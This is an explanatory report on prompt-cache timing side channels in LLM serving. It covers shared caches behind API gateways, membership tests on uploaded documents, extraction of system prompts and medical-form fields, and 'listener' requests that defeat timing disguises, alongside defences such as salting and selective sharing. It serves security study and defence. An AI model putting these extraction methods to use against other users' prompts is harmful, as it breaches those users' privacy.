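CacheProbe compared whole routes. A customer who switches from OpenRouter's credential to their own may also get different servers, a different queue and different reserved capacity. To find out which of these changes matters, Sun, Cai and colleagues examined gateway software in *KeyPooling* (2026). Sun and Xiao, who both worked on that paper, later wrote the study of hiding cache hits.

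They examined the code of six open-source gateways and ran five of them: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none of the five chooses the provider credential based on which customer sent the request, and three make a new choice for every request. Buying extra credentials for such a gateway spreads each customer's prompts across more caches, though the company may think it is separating its customers.

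Sun and colleagues mostly relied on the provider's count of cached tokens, which avoids guessing from response times whether a prompt was cached. Their test uses four requests from two customers.

| Request | Cached tokens if the customers share a cache | Cached tokens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The first customer sends a new random text | 0 | 0 |
| The second customer sends the same text | Some | 0 |
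| The first customer repeats the text | Some | Some |
| The second customer sends an unrelated new text | 0 | 0 |

The second request, sent by the second customer, tests for sharing. The first customer's repeat request checks that a cache entry formed and lasted long enough to be found. If the repeat returns no cached tokens, the researchers call the test inconclusive, because the second customer's request might have missed only because nothing was cached. The last request checks whether the provider reports cached tokens for every prompt.

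On each of the five gateways, the researchers put two customers behind one provider credential. With OpenAI's models, the four token counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 every time. With Anthropic's, where caching has to be requested, the pattern was the same, but the two nonzero counts were a little under 1,100. All ten combinations of gateway and provider exposed one customer's cache to another. Because the researchers chose to use one credential, the results show what happens when companies run their gateways that way, but not how many do.

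When the researchers gave the two customers credentials from separate provider domains on NewAPI and LiteLLM, the second count fell to zero, while the first customer's repeated request still hit the cache. A randomized experiment run directly on one unnamed provider had the same result. Customers with the same account and the same namespace (a label sent with the request) shared a cache in all five trials. They shared none in five trials with different accounts, or in five with different namespaces. If the change had no effect, the chance of a split that clean between two groups of five would be 2 in 252, or about 0.008.

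Details inside the gateway can undo that separation. In Sub2API, one adapter (the part that translates requests for a given type of provider) passed along a cache key that both customers used, so they shared a cache. Another Sub2API adapter derived a different label for each customer, which kept their caches separate. When two gateways were chained, the outer one's separate customer labels gave no protection once the inner one replaced them.

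Gateways may also be unable to get enough organizations or workspaces to separate their customers. OpenAI creates extra organizations only on request. Anthropic's own API keeps each workspace's cache separate, but an organization can have at most 100 workspaces. Even if a gateway with 10,000 customers and one Anthropic organization spread them evenly, each customer would share a cache with 99 others.

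### How common is the sharing?

Sun and colleagues sampled OpenRouter's rankings for July 26 to August 1, 2026. Before knowing the results, they chose the 28 eligible names of closed chat models among the 50 most used models each day. Twelve names had at least one route on which a second account could read the first account's cache. One had a clear negative result on the route tested, 11 were inconclusive and four were not tested.

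The 12 model names make up 43% of the 28, and 92% of the 13 whose tests gave a clear answer. They carried 33.7% of the token volume of the eligible models and 7.1% of OpenRouter's total. None of these percentages measures the share of customers whose prompts others could detect, because the researchers used only one pair of accounts, and a model name might cover several routes, of which only some share a cache. The volume figures show little more than that the problem occurs among popular models.

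On one route, the researchers also repeated the central comparison from CacheProbe. Two accounts using OpenRouter's own credential shared a cache in all five trials, while two customers with separate provider keys did so in none. This rules out a single cache shared by all the provider's customers, which seven providers had in 2024, because separate keys would then have made no difference.

Some gateways run by other companies shared caches too, though less reliably. Two services built on Sub2API produced cross-customer hits in 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid tests. One provider that the researchers reached without a gateway let two teams read the same cache when they sent the same conversation identifier. The researchers did not vary the identifier, so they don't claim it caused the sharing.

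On one production route, Sun and colleagues recovered a short sequence of words they had planted, which went further than checking for a known text.

### Why a clean test doesn't prove separation

Nine of the 17 providers in the 2024 audit showed no caching, but the test was too insensitive to rule it out. If only some probes reach a server holding the victim's prompt, the rest behave like ordinary misses, and the gap D can't be expected to exceed the share that hit. With 250 timings on each side, a cache hit on fewer than about 27% of the probes will usually go undetected, even if every hit is unmistakably fast.

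The Sub2API services had hit rates of roughly 22% and 13%, on very few trials. OpenAI through OpenRouter had a hit rate of 4.8%. At that rate the formula gives p ≈ exp(−250 × 0.048²), or about 0.56, which is far too high to indicate an effect. Detecting an effect that small by timing alone, at the 10⁻⁸ threshold, would take about 8,000 timings on each side, even if every hit were faster than every miss.

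In real traffic, the response times of cache hits and misses often overlap. Sun and colleagues went back to 380 replies that they could label as 151 hits and 229 misses, and tried to tell them apart by response time. They scored 0.518, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They had timed only complete replies, and a proper timing audit also needs the time to the first token, so the score is weak evidence of what a careful attacker could do. But it shows how easily a crude test can miss caching on services whose cached-token counts record hits.

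A test may also fail to create a cache entry. The prompt may be too short, or the service may cache only when asked, as Anthropic's does. The entry may expire or be deleted to make room for other data before the second account sends its probe, or the probe may go to a different machine. A same-user test catches some of these failures, but not those that affect only the cross-account requests. Even the four-request method can miss a shared cache. If the service doesn't store the first customer's opening request but does store the second customer's, the first customer's repeat will hit the second customer's entry, and the four counts will match those of two customers with separate caches.

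With enough tries, token counts give stronger evidence than timing that accounts don't share a cache. In CacheProbe's direct tests, Groq and OpenAI reported no cross-account hits. If all 250 tries counted and were independent, the true rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. Five tries without a hit, as in some of the KeyPooling comparisons, are compatible with a true rate as high as 52%. Fireworks' direct result relies on timing alone, so the test could have missed a modest amount of sharing.

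A provider could also pass a timing test by delaying cache hits so that they take as long as misses. The cache would still be shared, and Sun and Xiao found that they could read such a cache from the timing of other requests.

A positive result doesn't identify the person who sent the text, since a hit could come from any of the accounts behind the same credential. Every result applies only to one model on one route at the time of the test. Fireworks, OpenAI and the other providers can change their caching rules at any time, and outsiders would have to repeat the audit to find out.

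## What can one user learn or change through a shared cache?

A user who gets a cache hit can infer that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Sun and Xiao use the term "membership question" for whether a given text is in the cache. Ben can test this for the merger agreement because he already has a copy. Working out a prompt he has never seen is much harder, and researchers have managed it only in part and mostly on their own servers. If he could alter what the cache holds, he might also affect the answers Ana gets.

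### When a yes or no is enough

A snoop can most easily test for long documents they already have. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this on a live service in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. They built an app that summarizes uploaded PDFs and sent all its users' documents through one account at DeepSeek, a Chinese model company, so the users shared a cache. Many apps use a single account in this way. The researchers played both victim and snoop, using a list of 200 documents of interest to the snoop. The snoop identified the victim's uploads with 89% accuracy and wrongly flagged 5% of the documents the victim had not uploaded.

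Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose uploads could reveal its part in a merger or major lawsuit before the news is public. An investment firm that uploads a company's accounts could show its rivals which deal it is considering. In both cases the document may be public, but the firm wants to hide that it is reading it.

A hit is stronger evidence when the upload was already likely. Suppose the test catches 89% of uploaded documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the victim uploaded half the documents on a list, about 95% of the flags are right. But if an investor checks the accounts of 1,000 companies and a rival has uploaded only ten of them, the test flags about nine of those ten and about 50 others, so only 15% of the flags are right. Ben has one document and a good reason to suspect it, so a hit is much stronger evidence for him than for someone checking a long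 list.

In 2024, Gu and colleagues could not distinguish DeepSeek's cache hits from its misses by response time, even though DeepSeek's token counts showed that hits had occurred. Prompt length may explain why Song and colleagues got a different result. Gu and colleagues used prompts of 5,000 tokens, while Song and colleagues used documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and found that misses became slower as documents got longer, while hits stayed fast.

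The guessed text can be as short as a name. A personnel department's assistant might begin every prompt with the same instructions, followed by "Draft a dismissal letter for" and an employee's name. In a department of forty people, a colleague who knows the template has only forty names to try. Whether this works depends on how finely the cache matches. vLLM matches blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess also has to include the right words around the name. By default, OpenAI's newer models create an entry only at the end of the latest message, so a guess with the correct name misses the cache if the rest of the message is wrong.

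Membership also limits what anyone can learn by guessing. Sun and Xiao measure a test by its advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. Guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. Suppose the possible prompts are equally long and differ only in one stretch of whole cache blocks, the provider reads the text only to look it up in the cache, and no test for a single text has an advantage above ε. Sun and Xiao prove that the attacker's chance of guessing the secret is then at most

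m + (1 − m) · 2ε

where m is the chance of guessing it correctly without the cache. If 10% of a clinic's patients have the commonest diagnosis and ε is 0.01, the cache can raise the chance of a correct guess from 10% to 11.8% at most. A high advantage doesn't guarantee the reverse. Sun and Xiao point out that extracting a prompt also requires the victim's text to stay cached through many attempts.

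### Why an unknown prompt is harder to rebuild

An attacker who doesn't have the text must guess it from the beginning. SGLang can match any number of tokens, so the attacker can confirm one token before guessing the next. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 16 unknown tokens take at most about two million guesses. On vLLM, all 16 tokens in a block must be right before anything matches, and there are more than 10⁸¹ possible blocks. An attacker would use a language model to rank the likely next words rather than guess blindly, but the gap between these numbers shows why most work on rebuilding free text has targeted SGLang.

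Matching one more token also saves very little time. Song and colleagues estimate that computing one token's keys and values takes about 0.45 milliseconds on a model with 70 billion parameters, and about a tenth of that on one with seven billion. Internet delays easily vary by more than that. The audits described earlier looked for matches thousands of tokens long, and Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single additional cached token.

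Song and colleagues combined ten readings to build a detector that caught 99% of single-token hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits. If an attacker tried it on every token in the vocabulary, it would flag the right token and about 384 wrong ones, so the attacker also needs a model that puts the right token among its first few guesses.

If the attacker accepts a wrong token early, the rest of the search fails, because every later guess begins with the wrong text and can't match. The attacker also can't simply repeat a doubtful measurement, because the first attempt put the guess in the cache.

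### What the laboratory attacks recovered

Song and colleagues tried to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that developers put at the start of each request. From a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts, they set 200 aside as secrets and trained a model on the rest to predict the next token. A system prompt is a convenient target because the app sends it with every message, including the attacker's own. The attacker can therefore have it cached again at any time, whereas a private message may be sent only once.

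*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) targeted a medical form with a known template, in which patients filled in fields such as age, sex, medical history and symptoms. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer security conference NDSS, describes an attack called PromptPeek. It relies on SGLang's rule of running waiting requests with the longest cached match first, so an attacker can tell from the order of replies which guess matched best.

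| Study and target | What the attacker knew | Setting | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, system prompts | A large collection of similar prompts | The researchers' own SGLang server on a local network, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | 89% of tokens, at about 111 requests per recovered token; at most 81 tokens from one prompt |
| Song and colleagues, uploaded documents | The full text of each candidate document | DeepSeek's live service, through the researchers' own app and account | 89% accuracy, with 5% false alarms |
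| Zheng and colleagues, medical form | The template, and thousands of similar patient records | The researchers' own vLLM server, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | Under practical limits, 62% for the disease field and 12.5% for the whole form |
| Wu and colleagues, whole prompts or parts of them | The template, the user's input, or neither | A simulated multi-user service on one GPU, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model | 99%, 98% and 95% respectively |

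Song and colleagues' attack has to recover a prompt's tokens in sequence, so with an 89% chance of success on each token, it would recover about eight on average before failing. The actual results were similar. For the 100 prompts where the attack did best, it recovered about 12 tokens on average, roughly the first sentence. The best case, 81 tokens, was a paragraph from a travel-planning assistant. Song and colleagues say the main obstacle was their prediction model, which they had trained for only a few hours on one GPU, so a better model would probably get further.

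The 62% and 12.5% in Zheng and colleagues' study come from different methods of guessing. Their simplest method drew guesses at random from the medical records and still found the disease 45.5% of the time and the whole form 8% of the time. Much of the success therefore came from knowing the form and the kind of people who fill it in. These attacks were limited to five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens. Without those limits, the best method recovered 49% of the forms in full, but needed about 500,000 attempts on average.

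Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack can't link a recovered form to a particular person, which they consider a significant practical limit. It probably is one in a large public service, but in a company with thirty employees, an age, a sex and an illness could be enough to identify someone.

Wu and colleagues report the highest numbers, but their 99% counts prompts recovered "fully or partially". Their attack, PromptPeek, needed very few requests when the template was known. In one example, it found a user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 requests. These fields are easy to guess because they have few possible values, and they are details people expect a health app to protect. Song and colleagues point out that PromptPeek depends on SGLang's ordering rule, so an operator who served requests in order of arrival would remove its signal.

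### Would these attacks work on a live service?

Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts but could not do so in practice. They judged the simulated attack by Song and colleagues "currently unlikely" to threaten privacy in the real world because it ran locally, without network delays, and the attacker knew what kind of prompts to expect. It also needed the cache cleared between readings and over 200 measurements per token. They didn't rule out extraction, and they expected it to be easier when the attacker knows the template and only has to fill in personal details, which fits the results on the medical form.

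The objection about clearing the cache is now weaker. Song and colleagues cleared old entries from their test server without the administrator's command by sending unrelated requests, which took about five seconds. For ethical reasons, they did not try this on commercial services, where the cache is much larger and shared with other users. The later version of their paper also reduces the number of requests to about 111 per token. At March 2025 prices, they estimate that those requests cost $0.16 with OpenAI's o1 and $0.001 with DeepSeek's chat model, so price alone wouldn't deter an attacker.

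Other people's traffic is a bigger obstacle. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured its effect on a vLLM server that real users were using at the time. The study used a standard measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average time of a miss − average time of a hit) / typical spread of the times

With only the ordinary users on the server, d was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two programs sent a steady stream of extra requests, so most of the weakening of the signal came as soon as there was sustained competition for the GPU. Four or eight such programs lowered the average slightly more, but those further drops were within the range of chance.

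In a larger experiment with 120 runs, Abu Bakar varied how much of the time the extra requests overlapped with the probes. Another measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen hit returns faster than a randomly chosen miss, so 50% means no signal. It was 65% with no extra traffic, fell to 53% when the overlap was about 61%, and recovered to 57% when the extra traffic was nearly constant. This may be because intermittent traffic makes response times jump between one request and the next, while constant traffic slows everything more evenly. The data fit this explanation, but Abu Bakar did not record what the server's scheduler was doing.

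Repeating the test helps the attacker less on a busy server. If the attacker takes the majority result of nine comparisons, the calculated success rate is about 90% with no extra traffic, 56% at the traffic level worst for the attacker, and 70% under nearly constant traffic. These figures assume the comparisons are independent, so they overstate the success of an attacker whose own guesses enter the cache.

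The main drop also appeared on a separate vLLM installation spread over two GPUs, where d fell from 3.4 to 0.5. Two tests on SGLang were inconclusive, partly because the server was already sharing its GPU with other work. All the experiments used one model and one type of GPU, and the paper has been submitted to a journal but not yet published there. According to Abu Bakar, Wu and colleagues had seen a related effect, in which PromptPeek recovered less text with more than about 200 simultaneous users because the server evicted victims' prompts sooner.

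Abu Bakar warns against relying on a busy server as a defence, since an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. An attacker may also succeed while the server is busy by using a signal that traffic disturbs less. Sun and Xiao looked at how the server grouped requests into processing steps, which queueing delays disturb far less than they disturb the response time of a single request. When they replayed a record of real traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity, a single test still detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98.

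That result applies to texts the attacker already has, and it doesn't mean an attacker can read a stranger's prompt. Wherever users share a cache, the evidence supports taking the risk seriously for a long document that a few people might be discussing. There is still only weak evidence that an attacker could reconstruct free text on a large commercial service.

### Reading the stored tensors

An intruder who can copy the keys and values has a much easier task than one who can only time replies. An intruder who also has the weights can match each key in the lowest layer against the vocabulary, as a provider can. For a 5,000-token prompt and 128,000 possible tokens, that takes at most 640 million comparisons, which a single GPU can do quickly. If only the keys and values from higher layers are available, the intruder can still work forward from the first token, running the model on each likely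 continuation and checking the result against the stored numbers. Rounding may make these comparisons slightly less exact, but network delay and competing traffic don't affect them as they affect timing.

The paper *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), accepted for NDSS 2026, examines the risk that someone could recover prompts from a KV cache, and ways to reduce it. The risk has grown as software such as LMCache has moved caches out of GPU memory, because someone could now take them from more places. Staff with access to those machines could take the caches as an intruder would, and they may already have the weights.

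Encryption helps if someone steals a disk or copies a storage database without the key. It is less useful against someone who controls the running server, because the GPU normally has to work on decrypted data. A provider that holds the key can also decrypt the entries. OpenAI says it encrypts cached tensors in storage, which helps protect them from outsiders, but OpenAI may still be able to recover the prompts.

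Encryption also doesn't remove the timing leak. If the server decrypts Ana's cached agreement and reuses it for Ben, his answer still starts sooner. Zheng and colleagues point out that secure hardware and methods that compute on encrypted data don't remove this leak either when users share a cache.

### Changing what another user receives

When a prompt cache works correctly, Ben can't change Ana's answer just by sending text. If he sends a doctored merger agreement, Ana's prompt can reuse only the part before his first change, and that part is the same in both versions. But he can send enough unrelated text to push her entries out of memory, which makes her next request slower and, on a service with cache discounts, possibly more expensive.

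To change the words another user receives, an attacker would have to make the server pick the wrong cached block or alter the numbers in the right one. vLLM's maintainers published a security advisory about the first possibility in February 2025. vLLM then made its block fingerprints with Python's built-in hash function, which is not designed to stop someone from deliberately finding two inputs with the same hash. The chain of fingerprints started from the hash of Python's empty value, which has been the same on every machine since Python 3.12, so anyone could work out in advance which fingerprint a text would get.

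An attacker who knew a prompt in use could look for a different text with the same fingerprint and send it first. When the real prompt arrived, the server would use the planted block, and the model would respond as though part of the victim's prompt had been replaced. Information could also leak if an attacker's text had the same fingerprint as a block from someone else's private prompt and the model's answer reflected what was in that block.

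Accidental collisions were a much smaller concern. If 64-bit fingerprints are evenly spread and the cache holds a million blocks, the chance that at least two blocks share a fingerprint is about 1 in 37 million. The advisory was about deliberate collisions, which also required the attacker to know the victim's prompt and find a suitable match. vLLM fixed the predictable starting value in version 0.7.2, months before it made SHA-256 the default. The switch to SHA-256 matters more, because no one has found a practical way to produce two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

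*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) concerns changes to individual bits of the stored keys and values. vLLM computes the fingerprint from the tokens, so even a strong fingerprint still matches after the keys and values have changed. Every later request with the same prompt opening can then use the damaged block until the server evicts it. If the opening is a company's standard instructions, this could affect thousands of prompts a day.

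The same weakness affects caches kept in a shared database or on a remote disk. Someone who can overwrite an entry there could replace it with numbers computed from different text without changing the label or the bill. Operators usually focus on who can read such a store, but they also need to control who can write to it, or check the stored numbers before using them.

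## Can a cache be shared without revealing what others sent?

Ben can test for the merger agreement only because his request can match cache entries that Ana's request created. A provider can give them separate caches, which stops the leak but loses the saving on text they both use. Researchers have tried to keep that saving, either by sharing only text that looks harmless or by disguising how fast a hit is. So far the evidence favours separate caches.

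### Giving each user a separate cache

Separate caches don't require separate machines. The server can mix a salt into the fingerprint of a prompt's first block:

h_0 = H(salt, tokens of block 0)

Each later fingerprint includes the one before it, so the salt changes them all. If Ana's requests carry one salt and Ben's another, the same agreement gets two unrelated sets of fingerprints, and Ben's request misses the cache no matter how often Ana has sent the text. In SGLang, each user can be given a separate root in the radix tree, which has the same effect and is usually called partitioning.

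KVGov, the system described in *Governing the KV Cache*, computes each user's salt from the user's identity and a key that only the server holds, so other customers can't work out the salt. This adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request. The attacker in its threat model is an ordinary customer who can send any prompt and time the replies to the millisecond, but can't get into the server or use someone else's account.

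In the paper's simulations, salting cut the success of three published attacks from 100% to 0%. Both figures follow from how the simulation works, so the case for salting depends on the strength of the hash function. The simulation is more informative about a weaker defence, clearing the cache at the end of each session. Under that defence, PromptPeek still succeeded in 19.5% of trials and InputSnatch in 9.8%, because an attacker can send guesses while the session is open.

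### What separation costs

Giving each user a separate cache slows responses when many users send the same text. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured how often cached text was reused. In a collection of multi-turn chats, the reuse rate was 31% within a user's own requests and 9% across users. In a collection of task prompts, it was 0% within a user's own requests and 63% across users. Separate caches raised the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, and by 8% to 39% on one with 70 billion.

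Yan and Zhang measured a rise of 44% to 46% on a 14-billion-parameter model, with 500 simulated users sending public prompts. Both teams were proposing alternatives to separation, so they had reason to choose workloads that made it look bad. An assistant that mostly continues each person's own conversation would lose much less from separation.

*Governing the KV Cache* also describes a design that needs less computation because it adds the salt partway through the prompt. Suppose a prompt opens with 2,000 tokens of standard instructions and ends with 119 tokens from the user. If the salt enters only at the first block of user text, everyone can share the 125 blocks of instructions, and the server computes only the last eight. The estimated time to first token is 41 milliseconds, compared with 33 for a fully cached prompt and 150 for an uncached one, so the design would keep about 93% of the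 time saved by full caching.

Nobody has measured salting only the private part of each prompt in a working system, and vLLM's setting can only salt from the first block. Somebody would also have to decide where that part begins. Users could still find out whether others had recently sent the same instructions, which matters if the instructions are confidential.

### Sharing only text that looks harmless

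Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, decides block by block what users may share. Each new block starts private to the user whose request created it. In the background, simple rules look for details such as email addresses and phone numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious personal details, and a larger model examines the doubtful cases. Blocks that pass become available to everyone. If a shared block later attracts a suspicious burst of requests, SafeKV makes it private again.

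Chu and colleagues assume an attacker who can open any number of accounts, coordinate them and time every token of the replies, but can't see inside the server. They report that SafeKV has up to 2.66 times the throughput of fully separate caches and adds up to 40.58% less overhead to the time to first token. In Yan and Zhang's tests, at most 2% of attacks on SafeKV succeeded, which they attribute to sensitive text that the detector had judged public.

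A more basic problem is that the text a detector reads may not contain the secret. A detector could correctly classify a company's published accounts as harmless, and a rival could still find out from the shared cache which deal an investment firm was considering.

Sun and Xiao showed this with 48 Wikipedia articles cut into 429 passages. One user asked questions through a retrieval system, which pasted relevant passages into the prompts. An attacker who knew when the user was asking tried to tell which of four passages the system had put first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing. The passages are public, but an attacker who knows which one the system retrieved can infer a good deal about the private question. CachePrune, another selective design they examined, shares retrieved documents even at its strictest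 setting.

*CacheSolidarity* records each block's owner, serves the first hit by another account as usual, and then flags the block so that later hits are cut short. When Sun and Xiao ran its published code, a single test detected that first hit with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags also leaked information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because the position of a flag left by the victim's request determined how much of the attacker's next prompt matched. Sun and Xiao had to keep the protection switched on throughout because the public code lacked the part that activates it, and they fixed a bug that left old flags on reused memory.

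### Disguising a fast reply

If Ben learns from a fast reply, the provider could slow the reply down. Gu and colleagues suggested delaying hits until they look like misses, which would still save the provider GPU time. Adding a random delay to every reply is simpler. *Governing the KV Cache* simulated this in an ablation test (one that tries a system's parts separately), using random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. Simulated hits took 5 milliseconds and misses took 50. PromptPeek's success fell below 1%. InputSnatch still succeeded every time, but the simulation judged it by whether a text was in the cache, not by reply times. KVGov relies on its salt for protection, not on the noise.

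Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, delays replies only when a user seems to be guessing at text someone else sent. Because recovering an unknown text takes many guesses after the same opening, Mirage counts the new continuations each user sends after each sensitive opening, and the count falls over time. At the default setting, the first continuation gets a reply at full speed, and a second one soon afterwards triggers a lockdown.

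During a lockdown, the software that passes replies to the customer holds each one back until about 97% of replies to genuine cache misses would have started. It then delays the rest of the reply by the same amount, so that the tokens don't arrive in a burst that would reveal a cache hit. When several replies to prompts with the same opening are waiting, Mirage also shuffles their order, which defeats attacks that rely on reply order. The GPU keeps working at full speed throughout.

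Yan and Zhang assume an attacker who knows how a text begins and wants to recover the rest. The attacker can use several accounts, time every token and flood the cache to clear it. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Song and colleagues' attack found the hidden token in 92.4% of cases without a defence and in 0.2% with Mirage. With Mirage on a smaller Llama model, a user's first request for a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, about the same as with no defence, and requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. At 24 requests a second, the server using Mirage handled about 1.6 times as much work as one with separate caches.

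### Where the saved time goes

Sun and Xiao reviewed the published defences and found that the designers had all measured the leak from the reply to the attacker's own test. Sun and Xiao instead asked what the server does with the time it saves.

A server processes requests in steps. In each step it takes waiting requests up to a fixed number of tokens, runs the model once on all of them and releases the results. On the Nvidia L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao used, vLLM's limit is 2,048 tokens a step. If any requests are waiting when a step ends, the next step starts immediately. So when a cache hit lets the server skip 1,024 tokens of Ben's prompt, it goes straight to the next request, and those behind it move up in the queue.

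When a request hits the cache, the requests queued behind it also finish sooner, all by about the same amount. On an idle vLLM server, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

Ben can use this even if the server perfectly disguises its reply to the merger agreement. He sends the agreement, then immediately sends several requests made of random words, each asking for one token of output. Sun and Xiao call these requests listeners. They contain none of Ana's text, so a defence that delays only the reply to the agreement does not delay them. If the replies to them come back early, somebody had already sent the agreement.

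He can also make a small saving cause a large difference in timing. Suppose he adds 48 random tokens to the end of the agreement and follows it with a 2,000-token listener. If the agreement is in the cache, the server has 2,048 tokens to compute, which fills one step. If even 16 more tokens need computing, the end of the listener has to wait for the next step, and its reply comes one step later. In Sun and Xiao's version of this test, the listener's reply came about 153 milliseconds after a marker reply when the text was cached, and 304 to 309 milliseconds after it when the text wasn't. Four requests were enough for an advantage of at least 0.985.

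They considered a hypothetical perfect disguise that made the reply to the attacker's test look exactly like a cache miss. The attack never reads that reply, so its advantage was still 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

The attack is harder on a busy server because other people's requests can get in between the listeners. To find a 1,024-token text on a server at half capacity, the attacker would need to send 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. If the provider enforced its rate limits every second, an attacker using one account would need a limit of about 3,000 requests a minute, though the attacker could spread the requests over a few accounts.

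Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service, and they don't know the step sizes, routing or batching that such services use. On a different GPU, where vLLM's default limit is 8,192 tokens a step, their advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45. When four servers took requests in turn regardless of what each had cached, a single test for such a text had an advantage of 0.02 to 0.11. This routing also makes honest users miss the cache more often, so providers that want the savings from caching have a reason to avoid it.

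### How much delay would be enough

Random delays blur the shift, but the attacker can average over several listeners. Suppose k listeners finish one step before the test and k one step after it, and that a miss delays the second group by s milliseconds. If the server adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each reply, and the engine's own timing varies by σ_e, Sun and Xiao prove that the attacker's advantage is at least

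2Φ( s / (2·√(σ_e² + 2σ²/k)) ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Take a shift of one full step, 156 milliseconds, with one listener on each side, noise of 20 milliseconds and no variation in the engine. The square root is about 28.3, so the fraction is 156 / 56.6, or 2.76. Φ(2.76) is 0.997, which gives an advantage of 0.994.

The experiments gave similar results. With 20-millisecond noise on the replies of an idle server, the advantage was still above 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more. It fell to 0.67 for a 256-token hit, which shifted the reply times listeners saw by only 10 milliseconds.

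To cut the advantage to 0.1, Sun and Xiao needed random delays that averaged 9 to 16 times the shift, which added between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds to every reply, depending on the length of the hit. For the 1,024-token hit, hiding a saving of 0.07 seconds took an average delay of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. An attacker who compares the earliest reply in each group would raise the average to 38 times the shift, or about 2.6 seconds. Providers cache prompts to make replies faster, so they are very unlikely to accept delays this long.

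### What Mirage's proof covers

Yan and Zhang call Mirage a provable defence. In their proof, an attacker who learns at most C bits from each test needs at least about H/C tests to learn an H-bit secret. During a lockdown, hits and misses have nearly the same distribution of times to first token, and if the two distributions differ by at most δ, each test reveals at most δ bits. Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06, so an attacker would need at least 17 tests for each bit, or more than 600 for a 40-bit secret.

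The second part assumes that every guess counts against the same opening, that the opening is already in lockdown, and that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing extra. δ is also a measured value. Yan and Zhang got 0.06 from a classifier that used only first-token times and scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used the gaps between tokens scored 0.63 on the DeepSeek model. The same rough conversion gives a δ of 0.26, or about four tests for each bit. They acknowledge that a better classifier could raise the estimate.

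The proof is about recovering an unknown text, but Ben already has the merger agreement. He needs only one test, and it wouldn't be delayed, because Mirage answers a first request at full speed by default. An operator can set the free allowance to zero, but that delays every request for a sensitive text, including first requests from honest users. In Yan and Zhang's test, this raised the wait from 149 to 417 milliseconds.

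The proof also doesn't cover Sun and Xiao's listeners, because it applies only to the timing of the reply to each test. Mirage leaves the GPU running at full speed, so a cache hit should still speed up the requests behind it. Its shuffling applies only to replies that share the same sensitive opening, and listeners made of random words don't share one. If an operator treated all traffic as sensitive, Mirage might delay the listeners too and make them harder to read. Nobody has published a test of this attack on Mirage, so the weakness is an inference from the two designs.

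Mirage could also slow down some honest users. Its counter goes up for every new continuation of a sensitive text, so a paralegal who asks ten different questions about one contract would look like an attacker from about the second question. She would still get her answers, but with the delay of a cache miss.

### Why a visible benefit always leaks

Sun and Xiao argue that these failures have a common cause. A customer can benefit from a shared cache only through something they observe, such as a faster reply or a smaller bill, and that observation also gives them information about what others sent.

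They turn this into a theorem. Let ε be the leakage, meaning the largest advantage that any group of accounts within the rate limits can get in testing whether somebody has sent a particular text. Suppose k other accounts have sent or stored a text that Ben also uses. Now replace the text in the first of those accounts with random words. By the definition of ε, this changes the probabilities of what Ben sees by at most ε. Do the same with the second account, then the third, and so on. After k replacements, nobody else has the text and Ben gets no benefit from sharing it, yet his view has changed by at most kε in total. If the benefit is measured on a scale with range R, then

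Ben's average gain ≤ R · k · ε

Suppose Ben's software gives up after two seconds, so he never waits longer than that. If three other accounts use the text and the leakage is 0.01, sharing can shorten his average wait by at most 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06 seconds. If the leakage is zero, he gains nothing. With 100 other accounts at the same leakage, the limit is the full two seconds, so the theorem no longer restricts anything. The limit is strictest for text that only a few people have used, like the merger agreement. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the time saved, it doesn't settle whether a provider could share very common text, such as a popular app's instructions, with little leakage.

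The same leakage sets the limit on guessing, which was 11.8% in the clinic example. There the possible secrets differed in one stretch of text. If they differ in d separate stretches, the limit becomes

m + (1 − m) · 2dε

where m is again the chance of guessing correctly without the cache. If the clinic's forms differed in three separate fields, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 as before, the limit would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154.

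The theorem on gains applies to accounts whose answers have a fixed length and whose later requests don't depend on the content of those answers. If answer length varied, a long answer could reveal information through its timing even without a shared cache. None of the paper's theorems cover mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, although the listener attack also worked on the one that Sun and Xiao tried.

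### A shared cache that leaks nothing

Sun and Xiao also describe a way to share a cache with zero leakage. Alongside the real server, the provider runs a copy of its scheduler that doesn't run the model. The copy receives the same requests but treats every match with another account's text as a miss, and calculates when each step would end. The real server skips the cached work but releases nothing until the copy's step ends. Replies, refusals and bills all come out at the copy's times, so Ben sees what he would see if nobody else's text were in the cache.

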